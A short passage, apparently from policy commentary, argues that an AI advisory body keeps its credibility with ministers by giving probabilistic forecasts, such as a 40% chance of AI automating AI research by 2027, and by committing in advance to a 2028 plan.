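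If AI progresses slowly, an advisory body can lose its audience. If it announces that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and this doesn't happen, ministers will be less willing to pay for the next warning. If it instead gives a 40% chance and publishes in advance what it will do in 2028 if this hasn't happened, it can continue with the same plan.
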